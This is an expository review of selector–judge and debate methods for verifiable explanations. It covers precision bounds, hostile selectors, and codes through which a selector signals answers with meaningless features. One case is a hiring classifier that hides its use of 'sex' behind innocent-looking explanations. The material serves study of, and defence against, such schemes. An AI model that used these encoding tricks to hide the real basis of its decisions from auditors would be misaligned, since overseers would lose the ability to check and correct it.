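People want to know the precision of a piece of evidence before trusting it, but they usually can't measure it. A set of pixels large enough to identify a ship will probably occur in only one photograph in the collection, so there are no other occurrences to count. But anyone with a test set and a hostile selector can measure completeness and soundness.

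### From error rates to precision

Suppose the helpful selector successfully uses a certain set of features to support one answer, say "ship". If completeness is 90 per cent, at least 90 per cent of ship photographs contain one of these features. If a photograph without a ship also contained one, a perfect hostile selector would find it and fool the judge. So if soundness is 90 per cent, at most 10 per cent of photographs without a ship can contain any of them. Having *some* feature from the set therefore favours "ship" by at least 9 to 1.

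Two things can still go wrong. A single feature may be much weaker evidence than the set as a whole, and the hostile selector may overlook features that are there. Wäldchen and colleagues give each problem a number. The *asymmetric feature correlation*, κ, measures the first and is 1 if the problem doesn't arise. The *relative success rate*, α, measures the second. It looks only at cases that contain one of the helpful selector's features, and divides the hostile selector's success rate on those of the wrong class by the helpful selector's rate on those of the right class. If c is the completeness error, s the soundness error and B the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, then

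average precision ≥ 1 − c − (κ/α)s / (1 − c + (κ/α)s/B)

With equal classes and errors of 10 per cent each, the guarantee is as follows.

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 37% |

When the ratio κ is 6, the guarantee is no better than a coin flip, even if the judge is right nine times out of ten with a helpful selector and resists a hostile one nine times out of ten. A hostile selector that finds only a sixth of what the helpful one finds weakens the guarantee as much as a κ of 6 does. This can be avoided only where the hostile selector can try every selection, such as all 3,432 ways to show seven of fourteen columns.

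*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that answer questions from a document. One selector masks parts of the document to make the right answer likelier, another masks parts to provoke a wrong one, and the model trains on both. On hostile documents, wrong answers fell by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the original models, and by 2 to 50 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Parcalabescu, one of the researchers, later reported that, on five sets of questions, wrong answers from insufficient documents fell by up to 35 points compared with the original model and by 18 to 20 compared with standard training. The guarantee depends on κ, although these measured gains don't. Deiseroth and colleagues calculate that, with errors of 10 per cent, the chosen text carries at least 0.28 of a possible 1 bit of information about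 the answer, but their simplified formula omits κ and α, which assumes that the ratio is 1. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) state that neither κ nor α can in general be estimated from data. They use the theory to motivate their method and don't compute the bound.

### Fish and fruit

A set of features can be stronger evidence than any of its members, as the twenty words from the reviews show. Each word appears in a tenth of negative reviews and favours "positive" by 4 to 1, whether or not the words occur together. If they occur independently, 88 per cent of negative reviews contain at least one that a liar could show. If all twenty always occur together, only 10 per cent do.

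Wäldchen and colleagues take this to an extreme with a set of fourteen pictures of six different fish and six different fruits.

| Class | Pictures |
|---|---|
| "One fish or many fruits" | six pictures with a different single fish in each, and one with all six fruits |
| "One fruit or many fish" | six pictures with a different single fruit in each, and one with all six fish |

The helpful selector shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can, and the judge answers accordingly. This works for twelve of the fourteen pictures. It fails for the first class's picture of six fruits, which has no fish, and the second class's picture of six fish, which has no fruit. The hostile selector can fool the judge only on the same two pictures, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7.

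Every fish occurs in exactly two pictures, one from each class. Knowing only that a picture contains a trout, for example, doesn't help identify its class, so precision is 1/2. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the judge would err on one case in a hundred, but precision would still be 1/2.

Here κ is 6. Among the pictures with any fish, a given fish appears in one of the six in the first class and in the only one in the second. Its frequency is therefore six times as high in the second class as in the first. In general, κ is the highest average of this ratio for any set of features, taking the worst feature in each case. With κ = 6, the formula correctly guarantees a precision of at least 36 per cent. Ignoring κ by setting it to 1 would give a false guarantee of 71 per cent.

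The judge is being reasonable when he accepts a fish. Selectors who argue for the first class can show a fish in six of that class's seven pictures but in only one of the other class's seven, so finding one favours the first class by 6 to 1. A judge who allows for selection learns this from the selector's success in finding a fish. A person who later examines the trout for a feature that marks the first class won't find one.

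### Lies that a good average conceals

For the picture with six fish, the liar can show any of the fish and the judge will believe the false answer. Soundness is still 6/7 because this picture counts only once, and the liar always fails on the other six. The judge accepts false conclusions about unusual cases that contain many features that are spread thinly across the other class. If such cases became more common after the test, or if people who benefit from a lie could choose which cases to bring, soundness would fall sharply even if the judge and the selectors stayed the same.

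A soundness test also can't detect a lie if the test set contains no case that would support it. In one standard collection of photographs, water appears with boats so often that it predicts them well, and a hostile selector looking for water without a boat has too few pictures to work with. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that when completeness and soundness are good, an exchanged feature is, with high probability, either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the data.

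The hostile selector is useful only if the misleading feature occurs under both answers somewhere in the data, but an experiment by Turan and colleagues shows that a few counterexamples may be enough for it to outperform ordinary training. They used computer-generated scenes of simple objects, in which the training images linked a class to an irrelevant property, such as the grey colour of a cube, and the test images did not. With no counterexamples in training, their judge scored 94.2 per cent on the test images and an ordinary classifier scored 95.0. With 105 counterexamples, 1 per cent of the sample, the scores were 97.1 and 94.8. With 5 per cent, they were 98.9 and 96.1.

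Evidence for a false answer can also exist but go unnoticed because it is hard to find. In another construction by Wäldchen and colleagues, images in the first class have a few bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Each has a partner in the second class that contains the same pixels among many others. The helpful selector shows the bright pixels for the first class and one more pixel for the second, so the judge can always tell the classes apart by adding and counting. To fool him, the hostile selector would have to find pixels in the second-class image that add up to the fixed number. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. The judge is therefore sound only as long as the hostile selector lacks a search program good enough to find those pixels.

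### How hard it is to exploit the correlation on purpose

A company that wants to hide how its classifier decides might try to build a fish-and-fruit arrangement, in which a selector and a judge cooperate to pass every test while exchanging meaningless features. Wäldchen asks how hard it would be to find the features this requires. He describes the data as a network linking each case to the pieces of evidence it contains, which he calls certificates.

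His proof translates a known hard problem into this one. The known problem is to choose k people from a network of acquaintances so that as many pairs of them as possible know each other. For each person in the network, he creates one case outside the class. For each pair who know each other, he creates two cases inside the class and two certificates. The clean certificate occurs only in those two inside cases. The tainted one also occurs in the pair's two outside cases, so its precision is 1/2.

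The deceivers want to use as many tainted certificates as they can. Each certificate they use exposes two outside cases to a hostile selector, and the soundness requirement limits the exposed cases to k. They therefore need to find the k outside cases that share the most tainted certificates, which is the original problem.

It follows that no fast method finds the best deception in every data set unless P = NP. Wäldchen also shows that, if the Dense-vs-Random conjecture holds, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the best, where m is the number of certificates. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find unusually dense parts of random networks.

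The factor grows slowly. For a million certificates, m^(1/8) is about 5.6, ignoring constants, so a deceiver who could in principle lower precision to 50 per cent might get it down only to about 91 per cent. The theorem doesn't establish this protection for ordinary data. Wäldchen points out that it covers only the hardest cases, and that training a classifier, which people do every day, is also NP-hard in the worst case. A more practical obstacle is that the deceivers have to learn their arrangement from training data and make it work on new cases. The fish-and-fruit trick works on new pictures only if the same fish keep appearing.

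### Telling 2 from 4 and 6 from 9

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bound on handwritten digits, using only 2s and 4s in one set of experiments and only 6s and 9s in the other. Unlike Irving and colleagues' debaters, their selectors could choose any pixel, inked or blank. In some versions a program searched each image for the best pixels, and in others a trained neural network chose them.

Small sets of pixels recur in this collection, so the researchers could count how often each selected set appeared with each digit. The pixels selected for one 4 matched 13 images, all of them 4s, and those for one 2 matched 16 images, all of them 2s. The measured precision was never below the bound, which they had calculated assuming that κ and α were unremarkable. They take this as evidence for the assumption, but two pairs of digits are a small sample, and they ask for tests on other data.

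The bound was close to the measured precision with larger budgets but fell far below it with very small ones. One reason is that the judge tended to answer "don't know" to most images of one of the two digits while still recognising the other. Since the bound uses the worse class, a completeness of 20 per cent for 9s would limit the guaranteed precision to 20 per cent, however good the evidence for 6s was.

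Saying "don't know" can be the judge's best choice under the training objective, which in the experiments with 6s and 9s gave resistance to the hostile selector three times the weight of success with the helpful one. Suppose the best few pixels for "9" are available in 40 per cent of 9s and 20 per cent of 6s. If errors are simply counted, a judge that accepts those pixels gains 40 × 1 and loses 20 × 3, so it does better to say "don't know". It should accept only evidence that is more than three times as common under the true answer as under the false one, and with a tiny pixel budget, one of the digits may have no such evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for unequal completeness. That would make the judge answer "9" more often, but the hostile selector would also mislead it more often.

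The judge declines to answer much more often on harder images. Turan and colleagues trained a pixel-based judge on several collections of photographs and compared it with one that saw 32 *concepts* per image, which are scores for how well the image matches particular words.

| Images | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 15% | 96% | 83% | 99.99% |
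| ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes) | 35% | 99.7% | 67% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic (photographs classified by logical rules) | 43% | 97.7% | 75% | 97.9% |

A judge can achieve high soundness by seldom committing to an answer. The concept scores raise completeness without lowering soundness, perhaps because a patch of brown fur appears in photographs of many animals, while a high score for "beaver" appears in few. The comparison makes the concepts look slightly better than they are, because a program computes each score from the entire image, and a judge who sees 32 scores has therefore indirectly seen every pixel.

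### A debate that works with uninformative features

In these experiments, the judge receives evidence from one selector at a time. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example showing that their guarantee doesn't hold for debate.

Each case consists of an odd number and an even number that differ by one, and the question is whether the odd number is smaller. Every number except those at the ends of the list occurs in one case where the answer is true and one where it is false. For example, 3 is smaller than 4 but larger than 2, so seeing only the 3 doesn't help determine the answer. Each of these numbers on its own therefore has a precision of 1/2.

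In the debate, each side may show one number from the pair. The honest debater always shows the smaller one, and the judge answers "odd" or "even" based on the smallest number shown. If the pair is 3 and 4, the honest debater shows the 3, and the judge answers correctly whether the liar shows the 4, repeats the 3 or shows nothing. The judge is right for every pair, although no number by itself is evidence for either answer.

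If the judge had to evaluate each selector's number separately, the hostile selector could show only the 4, and the judge would assume it was the smaller number of the pair 5 and 4. The best arrangement a helpful selector and a judge can make in that setting fails in a third of cases. With κ = 2, the bound then guarantees a precision of only 1/6.

Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of this kind for debate would need further restrictions on the judge or the data. They are concerned with explanation, and an auditor who read the transcript would learn nothing from the 3. For a judge who only wants the right answer, the example favours debate, because an opponent who can add a number but not remove one cannot mislead the judge. The debate is also unusually easy, because the whole case consists of two numbers, and the liar can keep one of them from the judge only by repeating his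 opponent's number or staying silent.

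## Meaningless features that a judge accepts as proof

Stray ink in a 5 or a phrase of praise in a bad review supports a false answer because such features often occur when that answer is true. Features that nobody would count as evidence, such as scattered pixels or a full stop, can also convince a judge. One cause is that an already trained classifier may respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people, and a selector can search for them. Separately, a selector and a judge that train together can develop a code in which showing a certain feature stands for a certain answer.

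### Photographs with 95 per cent of the pixels masked

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched photographs for sufficient input subsets, small sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a threshold when all other pixels are masked. They began with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as bird, ship and aeroplane, and used images that a network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. To stay that confident, three standard networks needed an average of 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels.

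They then kept only 51 selected pixels (5 per cent) of each test image. Although the networks had trained on complete images, their accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and their average confidence rose by one to four points. With 51 random pixels, the same networks scored 10 per cent, no better than guessing. The search had found rare masks that worked on networks that had not learned to recognise sparse images in general.

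Four people tried to classify 100 of these images. They were right 19 per cent of the time when shown 5 per cent of the pixels, 40 per cent when shown 30 per cent, and 68 per cent when shown half. People score about 94 per cent on complete images. The comparison is a little unfair to people because the search chose the pixels to suit a particular network, but other networks did hardly better. One network classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, scored only 25.8 per cent on them. Two networks of other designs scored 29.2 and 27.5 per cent.

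Overconfidence explains only part of the result. When Carter and colleagues corrected the networks' confidence to match their real error rates, the average subset grew from 2.4 to 2.9 per cent of the image for one network and from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent for another. The third network's subsets grew to 8.3 per cent, but that network reached 99 per cent confidence on only 23 images.

### Bearskins and foxhounds

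On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1 per cent of the pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence, and this share varied widely by class.

| Fewest pixels needed | Share of image | Most pixels needed | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| bearskin (a guardsman's tall fur hat) | 1.1% | English foxhound | 40.0% |
| bath towel | 1.3% | bee eater (a bird) | 28.4% |
| wallet | 1.4% | trolleybus | 27.7% |
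| fire screen | 1.7% | Japanese spaniel | 27.3% |
| coffeepot | 1.9% | whippet | 27.0% |

Three of the five hardest classes are dogs. ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, so the evidence for a foxhound also has to rule out many similar animals, while few other classes look like a bearskin. The figures cover only images that the network already placed in each class with confidence, so they don't show how easily pixels from other photographs could support that class. If false answers followed the same order of difficulty, it would be much easier to falsely present a photograph as a bearskin than as a foxhound.

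The closest evidence about false answers comes from the networks' mistakes on CIFAR-10, where the pixel subsets that supported a wrong classification were consistently smaller than those that supported a right one. This is surprising because the networks were less confident when wrong, and lower confidence should mean that more pixels are needed. A very small sufficient subset may therefore be a sign that the classification is wrong.

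Many of the selected ImageNet pixels lay near the border of the photograph, away from the object. The pixels selected for a pizza traced the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light included sky. Bamboo isn't meaningless, since it accompanies pandas in photographs, just as water accompanies boats. The scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 are harder to explain this way.

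Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies. Averaging several networks helped because a subset of pixels then had to be sufficient for most of them at once, and so had to be larger. Deleting a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use also made the sufficient subsets larger. It raised one network's accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged images from 69 to 75 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points.

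### What a new network learns from the selected pixels

To test whether the patterns were accidents of a particular network or real regularities in the photographs, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5 per cent of each training image and tested them on the selected 5 per cent of each test image. The new networks were nearly as accurate as those trained on complete images. The researchers conclude that the patterns are valid statistical signals in the collection.

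Their own figures suggest another explanation.

| Pixels shown | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5%, selected by a ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, selected by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5%, selected by a VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 5%, random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network classifies them. ResNet20 is the least accurate of the three on complete images, but its accuracy rises from 92.5 to 94.9 per cent when it is given only the 5 per cent of each image's pixels that the stronger ResNet18 selected. Deleting pixels cannot add information about a photograph, but the choice of which pixels to keep can carry information about the selecting network's prediction. The new networks were probably learning to infer that prediction.

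They might read it from the pixels' colours, their positions, or both. Training a network on random pixels and testing it on the selected ones would help to separate these possibilities. The last row shows that even random pixels contain enough real information for about five times the accuracy of guessing. In ImageNet they contain much more. New Inception networks scored 71.4 per cent with a selected tenth of the pixels and 64.5 per cent with a random tenth, compared with 77.2 per cent for a network trained and tested on complete images.

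### A comma for one answer and a full stop for the other

A selector trained together with a judge can pass it an answer without any real evidence. Chang and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the selector reads a whole review and shows the judge one comma if the review belongs to the first class, or one full stop if it belongs to the second. The judge learns what each mark stands for and is right whenever the selector is right. Nearly every review contains both marks, so neither is evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

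Wäldchen and colleagues give a similar example with photographs of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky.

1. The helpful selector shows the sea in every photograph of a boat and the sky in every photograph of an island. The judge learns to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and is always right.
2. A hostile selector joins the game. Given a photograph of a boat, he shows the sky, and the judge answers "island".
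3. Training penalises the judge for these mistakes, so it begins to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. The helpful selector can no longer succeed with either and has to show something that only one class contains, such as part of the boat.

Until the second step, the judge's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose there are 100 photographs of each kind. The judge classifies all 200 correctly, although only half of the photographs containing sea also contain a boat. New test photographs wouldn't expose the code either, because the selector sees each one in full before choosing what to show. The judge's accuracy mostly reflects what the selector knows, and it is the same whether the selector passes on real evidence or a code.

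A selector can signal the answer to a judge with a single pixel. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and a judge together on handwritten digits, using an existing method called L2X. The selector showed one pixel per image, and the judge named the digit correctly 96 per cent of the time. No single pixel's brightness distinguishes ten digits that well, but an image has 784 pixel positions, so the selector can use a different position to signal each digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the complete case determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, a jointly trained pair rewarded for showing few features will do best by showing at most one.

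Wäldchen and colleagues also looked for codes in images of the digits 1 to 5. After training without a hostile selector, the judge's error rate stayed low even when the selector showed too few pixels to reveal much about the digit. Adding a hostile selector to training raised the error rate when so few pixels were shown, so the earlier accuracy had come largely from the code.

### Hiding "sex" in census records

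A company might want its hiring program to discriminate while its explanations look innocent. Wäldchen and colleagues used US census records to test how well this would work. They trained a judge to accept men and reject women based on a single entry chosen by the helpful selector. The selector could show "sex", but they could penalise it for doing so. They removed "relationship" and "marital status", which are closely related to sex, and used equal numbers of men and women.

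| Soundness of at least 90% required | Penalty for showing "sex" | Entry shown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | sex | the judge discriminates openly |
| no | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | the judge still discriminates, with "sex" hidden |
| yes | 3.5 | sex | the judge discriminates openly |
| yes | 10 | entries other than sex | accuracy falls to 0.45 |

The second row is another case of the sea-and-sky code. Every record has entries for education and working hours, so the selector can signal a person's sex by showing education for a man and working hours for a woman. A male applicant who received the explanation would see only that the decision depended on education. A hostile selector could defeat the code by swapping the two, so the original selector could no longer use it when the researchers required soundness. The selector then showed "sex" despite the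 smaller penalty for doing so. It hid "sex" again under the larger penalty, but then the judge was right less than half the time.

Wäldchen and colleagues describe 0.45 as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. That conclusion may be too strong, because the judge could also answer "don't know". Someone who guesses is wrong as often as right, but a judge with 90 per cent soundness should seldom be wrong. Many of its other answers were therefore probably "don't know", and the entries it saw could still have contained some information about sex. Education and working hours contain some, and an ordinary network that saw all the entries except "sex" identified the person's sex 75 per cent of the time.

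When "relationship" and "marital status" were put back in the records, the judge reached 71 per cent, mostly by using "relationship", despite the larger penalty and the soundness requirement. It needed no code, because an entry such as "husband" does indicate a man. The hostile selector prevents the use of uninformative entries, but people still have to decide whether an informative one is acceptable.

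The deception is easy without a hostile selector. For each of six common explanation methods, the researchers trained ordinary networks to identify sex while keeping it out of their explanations. Every network was right more than 98 per cent of the time, yet none of the methods gave much weight to "sex".

### How selection links a full stop to praise

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a selector and a judge can develop a code by accident, even from data with no misleading patterns. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Early in training, the selector may happen to show them slightly more often in positive ones. The judge sees only the selected words, so it learns to associate full stops with praise. This rewards the selector for showing more full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the association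 further. In one favourable beer review, the selector showed the judge only a full stop, and the judge correctly answered "positive".

The answer Y and the feature Z may be independent in the original reviews, so that P(Y | Z) = P(Y). But the judge learns from reviews that have passed through a selector g, so it learns P(Y | Z, g), which can be very different from P(Y | Z). Earlier methods treated the two as the same.

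Liu and colleagues trained a selector to show a tenth of each beer review without regard to the answer. A judge trained on these extracts was right about 95 per cent of the time on the same reviews. A judge trained on complete reviews was right about 58 per cent of the time on the extracts, so they contained little real sentiment. But the first judge did much worse on reviews it had not seen. It had probably memorised accidental features of the training set, which is a different fault from learning a code that also works on new reviews.

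One remedy is to train an attack selector to pick words from each review that make the judge give the opposite answer. If the judge treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attack selector picks a full stop from a negative one. The judge then learns to give each answer a probability of one half when it sees those words. The two kinds of training alternate.

Words of real praise also occur in negative reviews, so the attack selector will sometimes show those too. Suppose both selectors show a word whenever they can, and it occurs in a share p of positive reviews and q of negative ones. The judge's target is 1 for the helpful selector's extracts and one half for the attack selector's, so its best estimate for "positive" is

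(p + q/2) / (p + q)

The liar in Chang and colleagues' game has a harsher effect, lowering the estimate to p/(p + q).

| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Estimate with a liar in training | Estimate with the attack selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| "excellent" | 40% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate stays at 75 per cent or higher for any word that is at least as common in positive reviews, so real evidence still has most of its effect on the judge. A full stop also has some effect at first, but the helpful selector now gets a higher reward for "excellent" than for a full stop. That gives the selector a reason to switch wherever a review contains such a word. Once it does, the judge sees full stops only from the attack selector and learns to ignore them.

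The researchers tested the method on three sets of beer reviews, three of hotel reviews and two collections of graphs, which are networks of points and links. On the beer reviews, the attack selector very often reversed the answer of an ordinary jointly trained judge, but it succeeded only about 50 per cent of the time against a judge trained with the remedy. Meaningless words should produce a rate of 50 per cent, because these judges cannot answer "don't know". A high rate alone does not prove there is a code, because a negative review may contain honest praise that the attack selector can show. Better evidence is that, with the remedy, the selected words agreed more closely with those that people had marked as the reasons for the verdict.

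The table gives this agreement as an F1 score, which combines both the share of selected words that people had marked and the share of marked words that the selector found. In each case, the selector showed about a tenth of the review.

| Reviews | F1, ordinary training | F1, with attack selector | Judge's accuracy, ordinary | Judge's accuracy, with attack selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 79.7% | 82.8% |
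| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 96.0% | 96.5% |

On the hotel service reviews, accuracy was a poor guide to whether the judge saw the words that people had marked. The ordinary judge was right 97.5 per cent of the time, although people had marked only about a third of the words it saw. With the attack selector, the F1 score rose by almost 14 points and accuracy fell by half a point, but more than half of the selected words were still ones that people had not marked. The gains on the graphs were smaller, at 3.6 and 1.4 points.

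### When a hidden feature is the signal

Hiding a feature can also give the judge information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20 degrees, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. Temperature therefore matters every day. Suppose training rewards the selector for showing few features, and the judge sees a zero in place of each hidden one. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the judge learns that zero means warm. The predictions remain accurate, but the explanation includes temperature only on cold days.

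Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector can hide such a decisive feature, without losing accuracy, at least as often as the feature takes its most common value. In their tests the feature had two equally common values, so the selector could hide it half the time. Two existing methods came close to that limit. INVASE showed the feature in about 51 per cent of cases and L2X in about 58 per cent, although it was important in all of them.

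To solve this, they replace each hidden value with a random value of the same feature instead of a zero. A random temperature looks like any other temperature, so the judge can't tell that the selector has hidden the real one. With this change, the selector showed the decisive feature in every case in the typical run. The judge could in principle still detect random values from unlikely combinations, such as a hot day with high sales of hot chocolate. This didn't happen to any noticeable extent in the tests, even when the features were strongly correlated.

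Preventing the code did not guarantee good explanations. The researchers also tested their method on real credit-card records with artificial answers. In the three tests with a decisive feature, 28 to 39 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant.

### A judge who has never met the selector

Another way to prevent a code is to train the judge separately. Jethani and colleagues propose a check called EVAL-X, which trains a new judge on cases where each feature is shown or hidden by a coin flip. Because this judge was not trained on the selector's choices, it cannot have learned what they stand for. If the jointly trained judge accepts the selected features as proof but the new one does not, the selector was probably using a code.

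The frozen judge in the digit debate had the same protection. A frozen judge can't learn a code, but it also can't correct its quirks when a selector finds them. A judge that keeps training can correct them, but it may develop a code unless an opponent or a soundness requirement prevents this.

EVAL-X doesn't catch every selection made to convey an answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a deliberate attempt to game it using extracts from a data set called Movies. The researchers picked words according to how strongly each was associated with the answer they wanted to convey. With ten words or word fragments, the independent judge reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, high enough to pass the check. In a sense this result was correct, because words associated with an answer are real evidence for it. But the extracts don't show how a classifier reached that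 answer.

### Explanations made for a chosen answer

An explanation program that selects features for one particular answer can mislead even a judge who understands every feature correctly. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this problem label leakage. In their example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55 per cent chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the program leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80 per cent. In this case, the omission multiplies the apparent odds of a return by about 3.3.

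If the program knows the true answer when it selects, its extract can predict that answer better than the full case does. Suppose a loan file has one entry that favours "sound" by 3 to 1 and another that favours "unsound" by 3 to 1, so the full file leaves the officer at even odds. The program shows her only the first entry if the applicant repaid and only the second if the applicant defaulted. Either way, she gives the correct answer a probability of 75 per cent. She does better with half the file because the program used the outcome to choose which half to show. A researcher who scored explanations by how well they predict the answer would wrongly conclude that this program was excellent.

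Jethani and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears, on average, if the program selects without knowing the true answer. But a program that selects evidence for the answer a classifier predicted can still make that answer look too certain in individual cases. A doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes may see everything that points to a high risk of death and miss what points the other way. Several of the most widely used explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, select for one answer this way.

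The recommended alternative is to select features that keep the probabilities of all the answers as close as possible to what the full case implies. For the hospital note, the extract would have to include "denies", because omitting it moves the risk from 55 to 80 per cent. Developers can build this rule into an explanation program, but a liar has no reason to follow it.

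## Whether an informed judge or an opponent removes the liar's advantage

A judge can defend herself against a liar by working out what he would have shown her if his answer were true, or by letting an opponent choose some of the evidence.

### What silence gives away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who may hide data about his product but not misreport them. If the buyer can tell that he is hiding something, she should assume the worst. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. The seller of a 10 will prove it, so a silent seller's product is a 9 at most. The seller of a 9 then has a reason to prove that too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, so the buyer's suspicion leads every seller to disclose except the seller of a 1, who has nothing to gain by it.

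The argument fails if the seller may have an innocent reason for silence. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the seller's own test of the product is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is poor says nothing, and the buyer cannot tell him apart from one who learned nothing. A tight budget gives every selector such an excuse. The loan broker is allowed to open only three of the thirty entries, so he leaves twenty-seven shut whether or not the applicant is sound.

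The officer can still infer that the applicant had nothing better to show. Suppose the applicant opens two excellent entries and an ordinary one. If he would have opened a third excellent entry when he had one, the file contains exactly two, which is about 48,000 times more likely for an unsound applicant than for a sound one. A third excellent entry would have favoured "sound" by 1.7 to 1. The entries a liar leaves unopened therefore count heavily against him if he has too few excellent entries to fill the budget, but hardly at all if he has enough. With a budget of ten, only about one unsound applicant in 2,200 would have enough.

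*Selected Facts* analyses a case in which the judge wants a high average over several facts. In the outcome that suits the selector best, the selector does not always reveal the strongest fact, so the judge has to consider that the selector may be understating the case.

The judge can make silence more informative by restricting the selector's choice. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) showed that such limits can improve decisions. Suppose an applicant has five references, each of which is right 70 per cent of the time, and may show one. If any favourable reference will do, 99.8 per cent of sound applicants can produce one, as can 83 per cent of unsound ones, so the reference favours "sound" by only 1.2 to 1. The judge does better to rank the references in advance, in any order since they are equally reliable, and to infer that all those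 ranked above the one shown were unfavourable. The top reference then favours "sound" by 2.3 to 1, the second leaves the odds unchanged, and the third counts against the applicant by 2.3 to 1.

### The rule with the fewest errors

Such a ranking is one rule that tells the selector beforehand what will persuade the judge. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the best such rule in a case much like the committee of five described earlier. Each vote is again a coin flip, so all 32 patterns are equally likely. The judge wants to know which side has the majority but can hear only two votes, and each selector may reveal only votes that help his own side.

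In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) name the members Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward. A single selector argues for "yes" whatever the truth. If any two yes votes persuade the judge, she is wrong in the ten patterns with exactly two yes votes. She can reduce this to four by accepting two yes votes only if both come from women or both from men. Any three members include at least two of the same sex, so an honest selector with a real majority always succeeds. A liar with only two yes votes succeeds if they come from Alice and Beth, Alice and Christina, Beth and Christina, or Dan and Edward.

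No rule can do better with one selector. There are ten ways for exactly three members to vote yes. For each of these narrow majorities, the judge must either reject a true claim or accept at least one pair of yes votes from it. If she accepts a pair, she also accepts the false claim of a selector who has only those two yes votes. Each pair belongs to only three of the ten majorities, so three errors can cover at most nine of them, and any rule must make at least four.

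The improved rule works because it accepts only certain pairs of yes votes, which a liar can find less often but an honest selector can still find. It gives the judge no extra information about the votes, and two yes votes from Alice and Dan are as genuine as two from Alice and Beth. Under the improved rule, an accepted claim is true 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent when the judge accepts any pair, and every rejected claim is false.

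### Adding an opponent

Now suppose one side argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and each reveals one vote. If they choose at the same time, the best possible rule leaves an average of five errors. Under one such rule, the members sit in a circle, and the no side wins if it reveals the vote of someone sitting next to the member the yes side chose. In ten patterns, neither side has a choice that guarantees a win, and the outcome is effectively a coin toss.

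If the yes side goes first and the no side replies, the minimum falls to three. This rule achieves it.

| Yes side reveals the vote of | No side wins only by revealing a no vote from |
|---|---|
| Alice | Beth |
| Beth | Christina or Edward |
| Christina | Dan |
| Dan | Beth or Edward |
| Edward | Alice or Dan |

Two of the three remaining errors favour a lying yes side. If only Alice and Beth voted yes, the yes side reveals Alice's vote, and the no side cannot give the required reply because Beth also voted yes. The same happens if only Christina and Dan voted yes. The third error favours a lying no side. If Alice, Christina and Edward voted yes, the no side has lost the vote but can always give an acceptable reply using Beth's or Dan's vote.

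By comparison, a judge who only counts votes hears one from each side of a debate in 30 of the 32 patterns. She has to guess in those cases, so she makes 15 errors on average.

| Arrangement | Errors if the judge only counts votes | Errors under the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| One selector reveals two votes | 10 | 4 |
| Two sides reveal one vote each at the same time | 15 | 5 |
| Two sides reveal one vote each in turn | 15 | 3 |

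An opponent makes things worse for a judge who only counts votes, because the opponent's vote replaces one that would have tested the claim. Most of the improvement comes from the rule, and the opponent prevents one more error if the debaters take turns speaking.

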